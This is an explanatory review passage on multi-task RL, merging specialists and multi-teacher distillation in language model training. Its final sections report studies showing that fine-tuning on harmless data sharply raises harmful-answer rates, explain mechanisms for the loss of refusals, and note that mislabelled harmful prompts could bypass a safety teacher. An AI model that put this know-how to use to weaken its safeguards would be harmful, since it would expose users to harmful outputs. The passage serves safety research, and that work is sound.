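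The SFT and RL runs also differed in more than the training method. SFT used a learning rate over three times as high and mostly different data. It moved the parameters more than 200 times as far, so SFT that moved them less might have caused less forgetting.

### Why RL might interfere less

The usual RL algorithm in these experiments is GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question (16 in this case), and a program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. SFT gives every example answer the same positive weight.

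The advantages in a group add up to zero, so anything the answers' gradients have in common cancels out. Suppose a model with two parameters writes four answers and the first two are correct. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which makes the advantages 1, 1, −1 and −1. Let the answers' gradients, the directions that make each one more likely, be (10, 1), (10, 2), (10, −1) and (10, −2). SFT on all four answers would follow the average gradient, (10, 0). GRPO weights each gradient by its advantage before averaging, which gives (0, 1.5). It doesn't change the first parameter because raising it makes right and wrong answers equally more likely.

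Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the inner product between two tasks' gradients. For SFT, the bound is the product of the gradients' typical lengths, while for GRPO it depends only on how much the gradients differ within a group. They measured a typical length of about 7 for SFT and a typical difference of about 0.01 for GRPO. To first order, a GRPO step on one task should therefore barely change the loss on another.

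The argument explains why RL tasks might not interfere with each other better than it explains why SFT tasks conflict. It limits the size of the inner product but does not determine its sign. In one version of the analysis, Zhu and colleagues assume that all tasks share a dominant gradient direction. SFT gradients for different tasks then point in nearly the same direction, so training on one task should help the others.

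RL tasks can also conflict in the part that does not cancel. Zhu and colleagues found this when they merged the mathematics specialist with another specialist trained on puzzle games such as Sudoku. Performance fell by 4% in mathematics and 6% in the games.

They also report that RL changes nearly separate sets of parameters for different tasks. *To Mix or To Merge* instead reports overlap. Training each specialist changed about 30% of the weights, and any two specialists had many more changed weights in common than chance would produce. The changes to those shared weights tended to point in slightly similar directions.

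### Forgetting when gradients barely conflict

RL training on one task can lower a model's score on another even when the gradients for the two tasks are almost perpendicular. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with RL on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score rose from 43.2 at the start to 66.5 at the end of the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. Yet in a mixed run on the same domains, the cosine similarity between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero.

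Curvature could explain the damage. By the end of the mathematics stage, the mathematics gradient should be small, so the first-order rule predicts little effect from any later step. Suppose the mathematics loss is ½kx², where k is the curvature, and training has reached the minimum at x = 0. If the next stage moves x to 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 when k is 2, but by 1.0 when k is 200.

Ding and colleagues looked for the parts of the model where this might have happened. They selected units that were active in both domains, had changed a lot during question-answering training, and had been pushed in opposing directions by the two domains. Undoing the question-answering changes in a selected 9.8% of the model recovered 57% of the lost mathematics accuracy and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. Undoing them in a selected 1.3% recovered 20%, while undoing them in a random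 1.3% recovered nothing. This is good evidence that much of the damage was local, because the test changed the model directly.

The evidence for curvature is weaker. Curvature along the selected changes was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as along random ones at the end of the mathematics stage, but it was negative by the end of the question-answering stage.

The order of the stages can matter far more than any of this. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B with RL on mathematics, chat and instruction following. The final mathematics score was 59.9 when chat came first and mathematics second, but 0.9 when they swapped those two stages. Scores on general knowledge and logic did not collapse, so the model may have kept its mathematical skill but stopped presenting its answers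 properly. In preliminary runs, mathematics scores dropped sharply during the chat stage unless the earlier reward had required a strict layout.

Early training stages can also make later ones less effective. A model trained on mathematics first scored 38.3 on chat, compared with 47.9 for a chat specialist. Cai and colleagues found that mathematics training made the model's outputs less varied. RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so a model with less varied outputs has less to learn from.

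### Mixed RL against specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* reports the most favourable results for mixed RL. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 14 million example answers, then used RL to train a separate specialist copy for each of five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Each specialist trained for 400 steps, and a joint model trained for 1,000 steps on all five domains. The last column below shows the results for a single model made by merging the specialists.

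| Benchmark | Specialist in that domain | Mixed RL | Merged specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
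| IFBench (instructions) | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

Mixed RL beat the specialist on six of the nine benchmarks and took 58.3% of the GPU hours needed to train and merge the specialists. The specialists' total includes 1,452 hours for a merging method that involves more training. If the specialists were merged by simply combining their weights, mixed RL would take about 64% of the hours.

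Coding performance fell on both benchmarks, but data dilution could explain the drop. Coding made up about 22% of the mixed data, so the joint model trained on roughly as much coding data as a specialist does in 220 steps.

Coding scores were also lower in other mixed runs. In Zhu and colleagues' four sets of mixed RL runs, the coding score was always 0.9 to 4.3 points below the specialist's. In Ding and colleagues' mixed run, it was 48.6, compared with 52.7 for the specialist.

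When a task improves little, the cause is probably not that it has too little influence on the training steps. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled four tasks equally and found that the coding gradient was up to 3.9 times as long as the mathematics gradient, yet coding had one of the smallest improvements in reward. In a separate run on three kinds of mathematics, simple arithmetic had gradients up to 5.7 times as long as those of the harder problems, even after the model had almost stopped improving at it. Making the advantages add up to zero does not prevent this imbalance, because it removes the shared part of a gradient but does not equalize gradient lengths across tasks.

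Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often. The average score fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 points. PiKE, the pretraining method described earlier, also favours tasks with large gradients, but not on that basis alone. Wu and colleagues compared ways of mixing the tasks, so their results show that some tasks dominate training, but not that joint training is worse than separate training.

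Cai and colleagues found a larger loss from mixing mathematics with chat. Their joint model scored 58.9 on mathematics and 38.0 on chat, against 61.3 and 47.9 for the specialists. Each domain kept its full two passes through the data, so dilution does not explain the loss. Almost all of the chat loss came from one of three benchmarks, AlpacaEval, which uses another model to judge how often an answer is better than a reference answer. The joint model scored 26.2 on it, against the specialist's 57.2, but did slightly better than the specialist on another chat benchmark. When they added instruction following as a third domain, the chat average rose to 49.3, above the specialist's score, so there is probably no basic conflict between mathematics and chat.

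### Why the results differ

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, also compared mixed RL with specialists, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The joint model trailed clearly in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and by less in coding. The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| Study | Starting model | Domains where a model gives the reward | Mixed RL compared with specialists |
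|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | 4B, after extensive SFT | None | Better on 6 of 9 benchmarks |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.5B and 7B reasoning models | None | Worse in 21 of 24 comparisons, mostly slightly |
| Ding and colleagues | 4B reasoning model | Creative writing | Worse in 3 of 4 domains |
| Cai and colleagues | 7B pretrained model | Chat | Worse in both domains, but not on chat with a third domain added |
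| Lin and colleagues | 4B | Chat | Worse in all 4 domains |

The clearest losses occur where a model judges some of the answers. A program that checks a mathematics answer rewards only correctness, while a model judging chat may also reward style or length. This can't fully explain the losses, because most of the damage to mathematics in Ding and colleagues' staged run came from question answering, which has fixed answers. Their mixed model also beat the specialist only in creative writing, which has no fixed answers.

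The starting model may matter too. The model in *To Mix or To Merge* had already been trained on millions of worked answers in several domains, so it had less to learn about basic formats during RL. Cai and colleagues started from a pretrained model that had to learn how to lay out its reasoning at the same time as everything else.

Ding and colleagues also made their specialists harder to beat by training each one until it stopped improving and keeping the best version. *To Mix or To Merge* stopped all its specialists at 400 steps. A model merged from specialists trained for only 200 steps averaged 57.0, compared with about 61 after 400, so the specialists were still improving in the second half of training. Longer training might have put some of them ahead of the joint model.

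The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. After all four stages, Ding and colleagues' model scored 57.7 on mathematics. That is 14.5 points higher than before training, which makes the domains look compatible, but 9.2 points lower than the specialist's score. None of the studies varied the rewards, the starting model and the length of training separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

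### Merging specialists

Merging avoids joint training, and several developers of released models use it or a similar method to combine specialists. The simplest method averages the specialists' parameters. With five specialists, this shrinks each one's changes to a fifth of their size. In *To Mix or To Merge*, parameter averaging had a mean score of 53.7 across the nine benchmarks. Methods that add up the changes, or that discard small changes and resolve conflicts in direction, scored between 60.2 and 61.0.

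On-policy distillation scored 61.6, only 0.6 points higher than the best way of combining weights, and took 1,452 extra GPU hours. Mixed RL scored 61.2, between the two. Differences this small could easily change with another run. In on-policy distillation, the combined model answers questions itself, and training brings its token probabilities closer to those of the specialist for that domain. The merged model in the table of benchmarks above comes from this method.

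Merging specialists can also cause interference. When the researchers merged only the mathematics and coding specialists, the AIME 2024 score rose from 77.7 to 80.3, but the LiveCodeBench v5 score fell from 65.0 to 60.4. Merging the coding and tool-use specialists raised the scores on both coding benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues found that merging four RL specialists by adding up their weight changes kept 94–95% of the specialists' scores, compared with 65–67% for SFT specialists. These percentages overstate how much of the training gains survived merging, because they include what the model could do before the training. The 1.5-billion-parameter RL specialists had gained 9.3 points on average, and the merged model kept 6.6 of them. At 7 billion parameters, it kept 3.3 out of 6.5. A short round of further training, with 5% as much data, brought the merged models slightly above the specialists'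 average.

### Which answers become less reliable

The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 of the AIME 2025 problems discussed earlier and worse on 9. The paper's text gives 16 and 11, but its list of scores does not support those counts.

The joint model could solve more of the hard problems but was less dependable on some of the easier ones. On all nine problems where it did worse, the specialist had succeeded in at least 81% of its attempts. Gains on four problems account for more than the entire rise in the average, and the specialist had solved each of those at most 42% of the time. The number of problems solved in at least 95% of attempts fell from 14 to 11, although each model solved 15 at least 90% of the time. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a success rate near 100% has much more room to fall than to rise.

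The researchers also looked at which test questions each model had learned to answer since SFT. On most domains, the model made by merging weights matched the specialists' new successes more closely than the joint model did. Merging may therefore suit a developer who wants to keep a specialist's strengths.

The joint model was also poor at checking its own reasoning. Its average score fell from 83.3 before RL to 58.1 after it, while no specialist scored below 77. On instruction following, the joint model scored 27.5, although about 94% of its answers were correct. If the score measures how often the model's verdicts were right, the model must have judged most of its correct answers to be wrong.

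This may be interference, as the researchers suggest, but it could have other causes. The joint model had 1,000 steps of RL and each specialist had 400, so the longer training could have weakened this skill. The scoring also treated a missing verdict as a rejection, so a model that ignored the required format would lose marks even if its judgement was sound. When shown only its final answers, the joint model judged them slightly better than the model before RL did, so it had not lost the ability to check answers in general.

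### What the remedies gained

Cai and colleagues adapted PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient. Their version, Modular Gradient Surgery, does this separately for each part of the network, so a conflict in one layer does not alter the gradients in layers where the tasks agree. In training on mathematics and chat, it raised the average score over 11 benchmarks by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for Qwen, compared with plain mixing.

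Ordinary PCGrad already gained 4.2 and 3.8 points, so correcting gradients part by part added little. AlpacaEval alone accounts for 3.0 points of Modular Gradient Surgery's 4.5-point gain in Qwen. With three domains, the method gained 5.3 points in Llama but only 0.4 in Qwen, where plain mixing no longer hurt chat. Correcting the gradients took under three minutes of a 30-hour run, a far smaller overhead than PCGrad had on CelebA.

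Lin and colleagues tested it independently on mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, and compared it with their own method. They argue that damage can arise when one training step reverses the effect of the step before. Their method gives one domain the most weight at each step. If the previous step made a token in that domain's answers less likely, the method discourages the next step from making it more likely again. The table gives average scores out of 100. The larger model is a mixture of experts.

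| Training | 30B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 22.4 |
| Plain mixed RL | 43.0 | 35.1 |
| Mixed RL with a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| Modular Gradient Surgery | 45.6 | 32.7 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 48.2 | 37.4 |

Modular Gradient Surgery scored 2.6 points higher than plain mixed RL in the larger model but 2.4 points lower in the smaller one, where its coding score was less than half that of mixed RL. Lin and colleagues' method came first in both models, leading the next best method by 5.7% in the larger one but only 0.9% in the smaller one, where a standard penalty did almost as well. As in the earlier tests of PCGrad, a simple baseline can match much of a special method's apparent gain.

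The new method is also sensitive to how it weights the domains. In the smaller model, weighting them equally and leaving the rest of the method unchanged cut the average score to 18.2, below the score before any RL. Even in the larger model, instruction following ended up slightly worse than before training.

A much simpler remedy worked well for damage from staged training. Ding and colleagues gave the model a short extra round of mathematics training after the four stages. Its mathematics score rose from 57.7 to 66.0, close to the specialist's 66.8, while creative writing fell by 0.6 points and the other two domains improved slightly. The model averaged 66.4 over the four domains, compared with 65.6 for plain mixed training. Each result comes from a single run, so that difference may be chance, but the gain of more than eight points in mathematics is much less likely to be. To use this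 remedy, a developer has to test each domain separately to find which one has declined.

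## Reports on released models: training specialists, then combining them

Several developers of large language models now train a separate specialist for each domain, then use all the specialists to teach one model. Five technical reports describe versions of this method: Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) and Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as other models trained this way.

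The developers give different reasons for it:

| Model | Specialists | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Several, including mathematics, coding, search and safety | Improving one skill can make others worse |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Merging weights or using mixed RL often lowers performance |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Five, mostly for coding and tool use | Merging weights or fine-tuning on domains in turn causes a "see-saw effect" |
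| Motif 3 | Seven | Domains differ in how fast answers can be checked and how much rewards vary, and mixing unrelated rewards links their failures |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | Each specialist can peak in its own domain, but is too unbalanced to release alone |

In the see-saw effect, a gain in one domain comes with a loss in another. KwaiKAT attributes it to merging weights and to staged SFT, not to mixed training. That is a reason to change how specialists are combined, but not to train them separately in the first place. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Xiaomi's method, attributes the effect to mixed RL as well.

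Motif 3's training shows how two rewards can conflict. One specialist learns to abstain, or decline to answer, when the evidence is too weak. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.333 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.2, which is less than it would get by abstaining. Guessing is the better choice under a reward that counts only correct answers, because abstaining then gets 0. A model trained on both rewards has to learn when each applies.

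### How one student learns from several teachers

Developers call the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. *To Mix or To Merge* used it to combine specialists, as described earlier. In full, it works like this:

1. The developer trains a general model with SFT.
2. Copies of that model become specialists, usually through RL on one domain or a few related ones. These are the teachers, and their parameters stay fixed from then on.
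3. Another copy of the general model becomes the student. It receives a prompt and writes an answer.
4. The prompt's domain selects one teacher.
5. The teacher processes the student's answer and, at each position, calculates how probable it finds the possible next tokens.
6. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The developer repeats steps 3 to 6 with prompts from all the domains, then releases only the student, so nobody has to send each request to the right specialist.

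The usual training loss is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

Reverse KL = sum over possible tokens of [student's probability × ln(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)]

Training averages this over the positions in the student's answers. Suppose that only two tokens can come next, "yes" and "no". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5 each. The loss is:

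0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

If training moves the student to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.15. It reaches zero when the two models agree.

Xiaomi and Motif Technologies save computation by using only the probabilities of the token the student wrote. The training signal is ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability). If the student wrote "yes", the signal is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = +0.59, and training makes "yes" more likely. If it wrote "no", the signal is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −1.61, and training makes "no" less likely. This works like the advantage in RL, except that every token gets its own score. *DeepSeek-V4* and Upstage instead use the probabilities of all possible tokens, which makes the signal less noisy.

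The method can break down on long tasks. As the student's answer grows, it may drift into situations that were absent from the teacher's training, where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. KwaiKAT therefore starts with SFT on the specialists' answers, to bring the student closer to the specialists. Later, it compares the student's and teacher's most likely tokens at each position. Training gives the teacher's signal less weight where the two lists have little in common, and excludes the rest of the answer if the overlap stays too low for several tokens in a row.

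### How much of each specialist's skill survives

MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture of experts with 309 billion parameters, has the most detailed published results. The table shows the score before distillation, the best specialist's score and the combined model's score. The last column is the share of the specialist's gain that the combined model kept. The instruction-following result comes from Ma and colleagues.

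| Benchmark | Before | Specialist | Combined | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
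| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

The combined model matched or beat the specialists in mathematics, coding and tool use. Distillation may not explain all of this, because Xiaomi by default adds an ordinary RL reward for good final answers. Upstage omits that reward and accepts that its student is then less likely to surpass its teachers.

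Web search kept less than a third of its gain, possibly because its specialist came from SFT, whereas the other specialists in the table came from RL. Ma and colleagues found that a teacher must be similar to the student. When they replaced a smaller model's mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model whose probabilities were further from the student's, the student's AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6. With another version of the distillation loss, it fell below 1. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, SFT moved models much further than RL did, so an SFT specialist may be harder to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation on MiMo-V2-Flash.

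On five other benchmarks, no specialist beat the student's starting score. The student's score changed by between −0.6 and +4.1 points on four of them, but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing. These results do not fully support Xiaomi's description of the method as combining skills without the traditional trade-offs.

*Open-MOPD* (2026) suggests one reason why some domains lose more than others. In controlled tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers always chose the correct teacher, but the combined model still fell short of the specialists, by very different amounts in different domains. They found that a domain's influence on training depends on how many tokens its answers contain, not on how many prompts it has. If mathematics answers average 10,000 tokens and chat answers 500, a developer who uses equal numbers of prompts can unintentionally give mathematics 20 times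 the weight of chat. Averaging the loss within each answer first, as Ma and colleagues do, gives every answer the same weight.

### Safety and abstention

Two of Solar Open 2's twelve specialists are for safety and abstention. Upstage published no scores for either specialist and no safety or abstention benchmark for the combined model, so it is unknown whether the combined model kept their skills.

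The closest evidence is a blind comparison of Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar Open 2's answer was better in 44.1% of turns and worse in 26.6%, and safety was one of the areas where it led by most. But Upstage attributes its lead on safety to knowledge of Korean norms, such as which requests count as harmful in Korea. Solar Open 2 could have that advantage and still be less safe than its own safety specialist.

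Motif 3 learned safety from its chat specialist and learned to abstain when unsure from its long-context specialist. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it got 30.1% of answers right and scored 71.6 for avoiding unsupported answers, the third-highest score among six models. The combined model can evidently still hold back from guessing, but Motif Technologies doesn't report the long-context specialist's score for comparison. Xiaomi also trained a safety specialist, but its comparison of specialists with the combined model omits safety.

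The missing scores matter more because of how these systems choose teachers. Most use the prompt's domain label, according to *MOPD-Router*. If a harmful request were labeled "coding", the student would learn from the coding specialist's probabilities, even if the safety specialist would have refused.

### Does distillation beat mixed training?

Ma and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They trained specialists for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then tried several ways of combining all three skills in one model. The table shows how much of each specialist's gain the final model achieved.

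| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mixed RL | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 72% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Staged RL | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |

Mixed RL used about as many samples in each domain as the specialists did, so data dilution does not explain why it scored lower. Interference may be the cause, but the gap is small enough that chance could explain some of it. In software engineering, the mixed model solved 244 of 500 tasks and the specialist solved 256, with a single attempt at each. The distilled model solved 252, eight more than the mixed model, and those eight tasks account for more than 60% of its average lead over mixed RL.

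*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, October 2026) found no such shortfall. The comparison covered four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One setting combined specialists in mathematics, instruction following and an agent task, in which the model acts over several steps. The other combined three agent specialists, for household tasks in a text game, online shopping and database queries. Mixed RL on the 8-billion-parameter model recovered 102.3% of the specialists' gains in the first setting and 100.3% in the second, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 1.2 points across three runs.

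The study mainly aimed to compare on-policy distillation with off-policy methods that need less compute and train on answers the specialists had already written. The simplest is SFT on the specialists' successful answers. Another, soft distillation, also uses the specialists' probabilities for all possible tokens. In an intermediate method, the student writes its own answers, but the earlier steps of each task come from a specialist's record.

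When the specialists were the same size as the student, all four methods recovered nearly the same share of the gains. But on-policy distillation took 14.8 times as many GPU hours as SFT in the first setting and 23.1 times as many in the second.

The methods differed more on benchmarks outside the training domains. The table shows the average change on these benchmarks, in points, for the 8-billion-parameter model.

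| Method | Mathematics, instructions and an agent task | Three agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on specialists' answers | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Soft distillation | −1.6 | −3.3 |
| Intermediate method | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| On-policy distillation | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Merged weights | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Mixed RL | −0.4 | +2.1 |

A developer who tested only the trained domains would miss the damage from the off-policy methods. Higher learning rates may have contributed to that damage, since in at least one case the off-policy methods worked best at rates about five times those that worked best for the on-policy methods.

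With larger teachers, on-policy distillation recovered a smaller share of the specialists' gains. SFT still recovered most of them but did more damage outside the trained domains. The weaker on-policy result fits Ma and colleagues' finding that on-policy distillation works poorly when the teacher differs too much from the student.

Xie and colleagues also re-ran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation. Much of the method's apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline, as with PCGrad. Its lead shrank in all four comparisons once they trained the SFT version only on successful answers and tuned each method's learning rate separately. In their own experiments, the learning rate alone changed the SFT validation score by up to 11.3 points.

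The two studies disagree about both SFT and mixed RL. Ma and colleagues used a larger model and included software engineering, which may be harder to combine with other skills. They may also have tuned their baselines less thoroughly. The earlier comparison in *To Mix or To Merge* found little difference between mixed RL and distillation.

### Other reasons to train specialists separately

Developers who pay to train up to a dozen specialists probably expect mixed training to work less well. Their experience is some evidence that it does, particularly since they work with much larger models than most researchers can afford to train. But most of the reports give no results for the same model trained with well-tuned mixed RL, so they do not show how much interference the developers avoided.

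Separate training also makes the work easier to organise. Ma and colleagues point out that each team can choose its own rewards and settings and work in parallel with the others. If a run fails or needs new settings, only that domain's training has to restart, rather than a mixed run covering every domain.

Separate training also makes scheduling easier. A program can check many mathematics answers almost immediately, but a terminal task for Motif 3 can take up to 100 turns and an hour. In a mixed run, fast domains may have to wait for slow ones. These advantages would justify separate training even if the domains did not interfere with each other.

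The developers still mix some tasks. Motif Technologies grouped 13 kinds of task into six RL runs, putting related ones together, and Upstage ran RL on a broad mix of science and mathematics tasks before it trained any specialists. The final distillation is also joint training, because one set of parameters learns from every teacher. Training specialists first postpones the mixing to that stage, where the domains can still interfere with each other.

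## Controlled experiments: does training on other tasks weaken safety behaviour?

Refusing harmful requests is a task like any other. Most tests send the model harmful requests and measure the harmful-answer rate, which is the share it answers instead of refusing. Another model usually judges the responses. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

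As in other domains, safety training can come before training on other tasks or be mixed in with it. Most of the evidence is about the first case, where the model often refuses far fewer harmful requests after the later training. Adding well-chosen safety examples to the later training data can prevent much of this decline, but the model often starts refusing more harmless requests too.

### Harmless training data, fewer refusals

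Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned chat models on ordinary, harmless data. After one pass through Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, the harmful-answer rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rates slightly less. Safety weakened more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others in every run.

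Newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The rate of harmful answers rose by at least 10 points in 84 of them.

The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. The researchers fine-tuned seven of the models with LoRA three times on each dataset, giving 21 runs per dataset. Refusals weakened by at least 10 points in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 on Dolly and 15 on a set of coding instructions. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually changed the rate by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points. Results varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, so a single safety test of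 a single run can mislead.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same Alpaca data. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge.

| Training | Harmful-answer rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
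| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Guo and colleagues argue that safety is much more fragile than other skills. The full fine-tuning runs are weak evidence for this because they also badly damaged general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, the MMLU score was close to the 25% that guessing would give. LoRA training on 5,000 examples is a better test, because it lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points while raising the harmful-answer rate by almost 39 points.

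More safety training beforehand gave little protection. A version trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples had a starting rate of 0%, but this rose to 59.6% after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

Developers may also weaken refusals if they choose training settings only for accuracy on the new task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and found that a higher learning rate usually improved accuracy on the task but did more damage to safety.

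### Can the model still tell what is harmful?

A model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

The probes worked as well as before at the last token of the request. They scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests.

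The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins. In versions with weakened refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests there had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other versions. The harmful requests that a model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

The probes were less accurate on requests from other sources, where versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusals.

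Guo and colleagues found that refusals were easy to restore. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the harmful-answer rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the model's answer with an apology, without any further training, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less. This shows that the model can still complete a refusal, but not that it recognises harm, since an apology might also make it refuse harmless requests.

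They also copied the final layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. They take this as evidence that the damage lies in the last layers. But the final layer's output directly determines the next token, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage began.

### The geometric account

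Random directions barely overlap in a model with billions of parameters, so if safety depends on only a few directions, training on an unrelated task should hardly affect it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation of why it often does. Their account has three conditions:

1. Safety depends on a few directions along which its loss curves sharply, so a small movement does a lot of damage.
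2. At first, the new task's gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions.
3. As the parameters change, the curvature of the new task's loss turns its gradient towards them.

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how this can happen. Suppose the new task is to make y × (1 + x) equal 1, with half the squared error as its loss. The safety loss is 50x². Training on the new task starts at x = y = 0, where the safety loss is zero.

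1. At the start, the task's gradient is (0, −1). Only y moves, so safety appears to be unaffected.
2. Once y is above zero, raising x also helps with the task, so training begins to move x.
3. After a short training time t, y is about t and x is about t²/2.
4. The safety loss is then about 50 × (t²/2)² = 12.5t⁴. Doubling a short training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

If training continues until the task loss is zero, it ends at about x = 0.27 and y = 0.79, with a safety loss of 3.7. Both losses are zero at x = 0 and y = 1, and training on them together would find that solution. The geometric account can therefore explain damage in sequential training even when a single model could do both tasks perfectly.

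Springer and colleagues proved that if all three conditions hold, the damage early in training grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time. The proof covers idealised training with infinitely small steps and assumes for simplicity that the original model is already perfect at the safety task, though weaker assumptions are enough. The researchers call the damage "structurally inevitable", but that claim depends on the third condition, which they did not measure in a language model because doing so would take too much computation.

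They did measure curvature, using gradients from 100 safe answers, and found it concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires. Some concentration was guaranteed because 100 gradients can reveal at most 100 directions, but the steep decline in curvature among those directions is evidence that the condition holds.

They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sharply curved directions. Fully fine-tuned models generally moved further along them when trained on the datasets that did the most damage, such as one of bad medical advice. With LoRA there was no clear relationship. The calculation uses only the total change in the parameters, so it cannot show whether the gradient began perpendicular to the safety directions and turned later.

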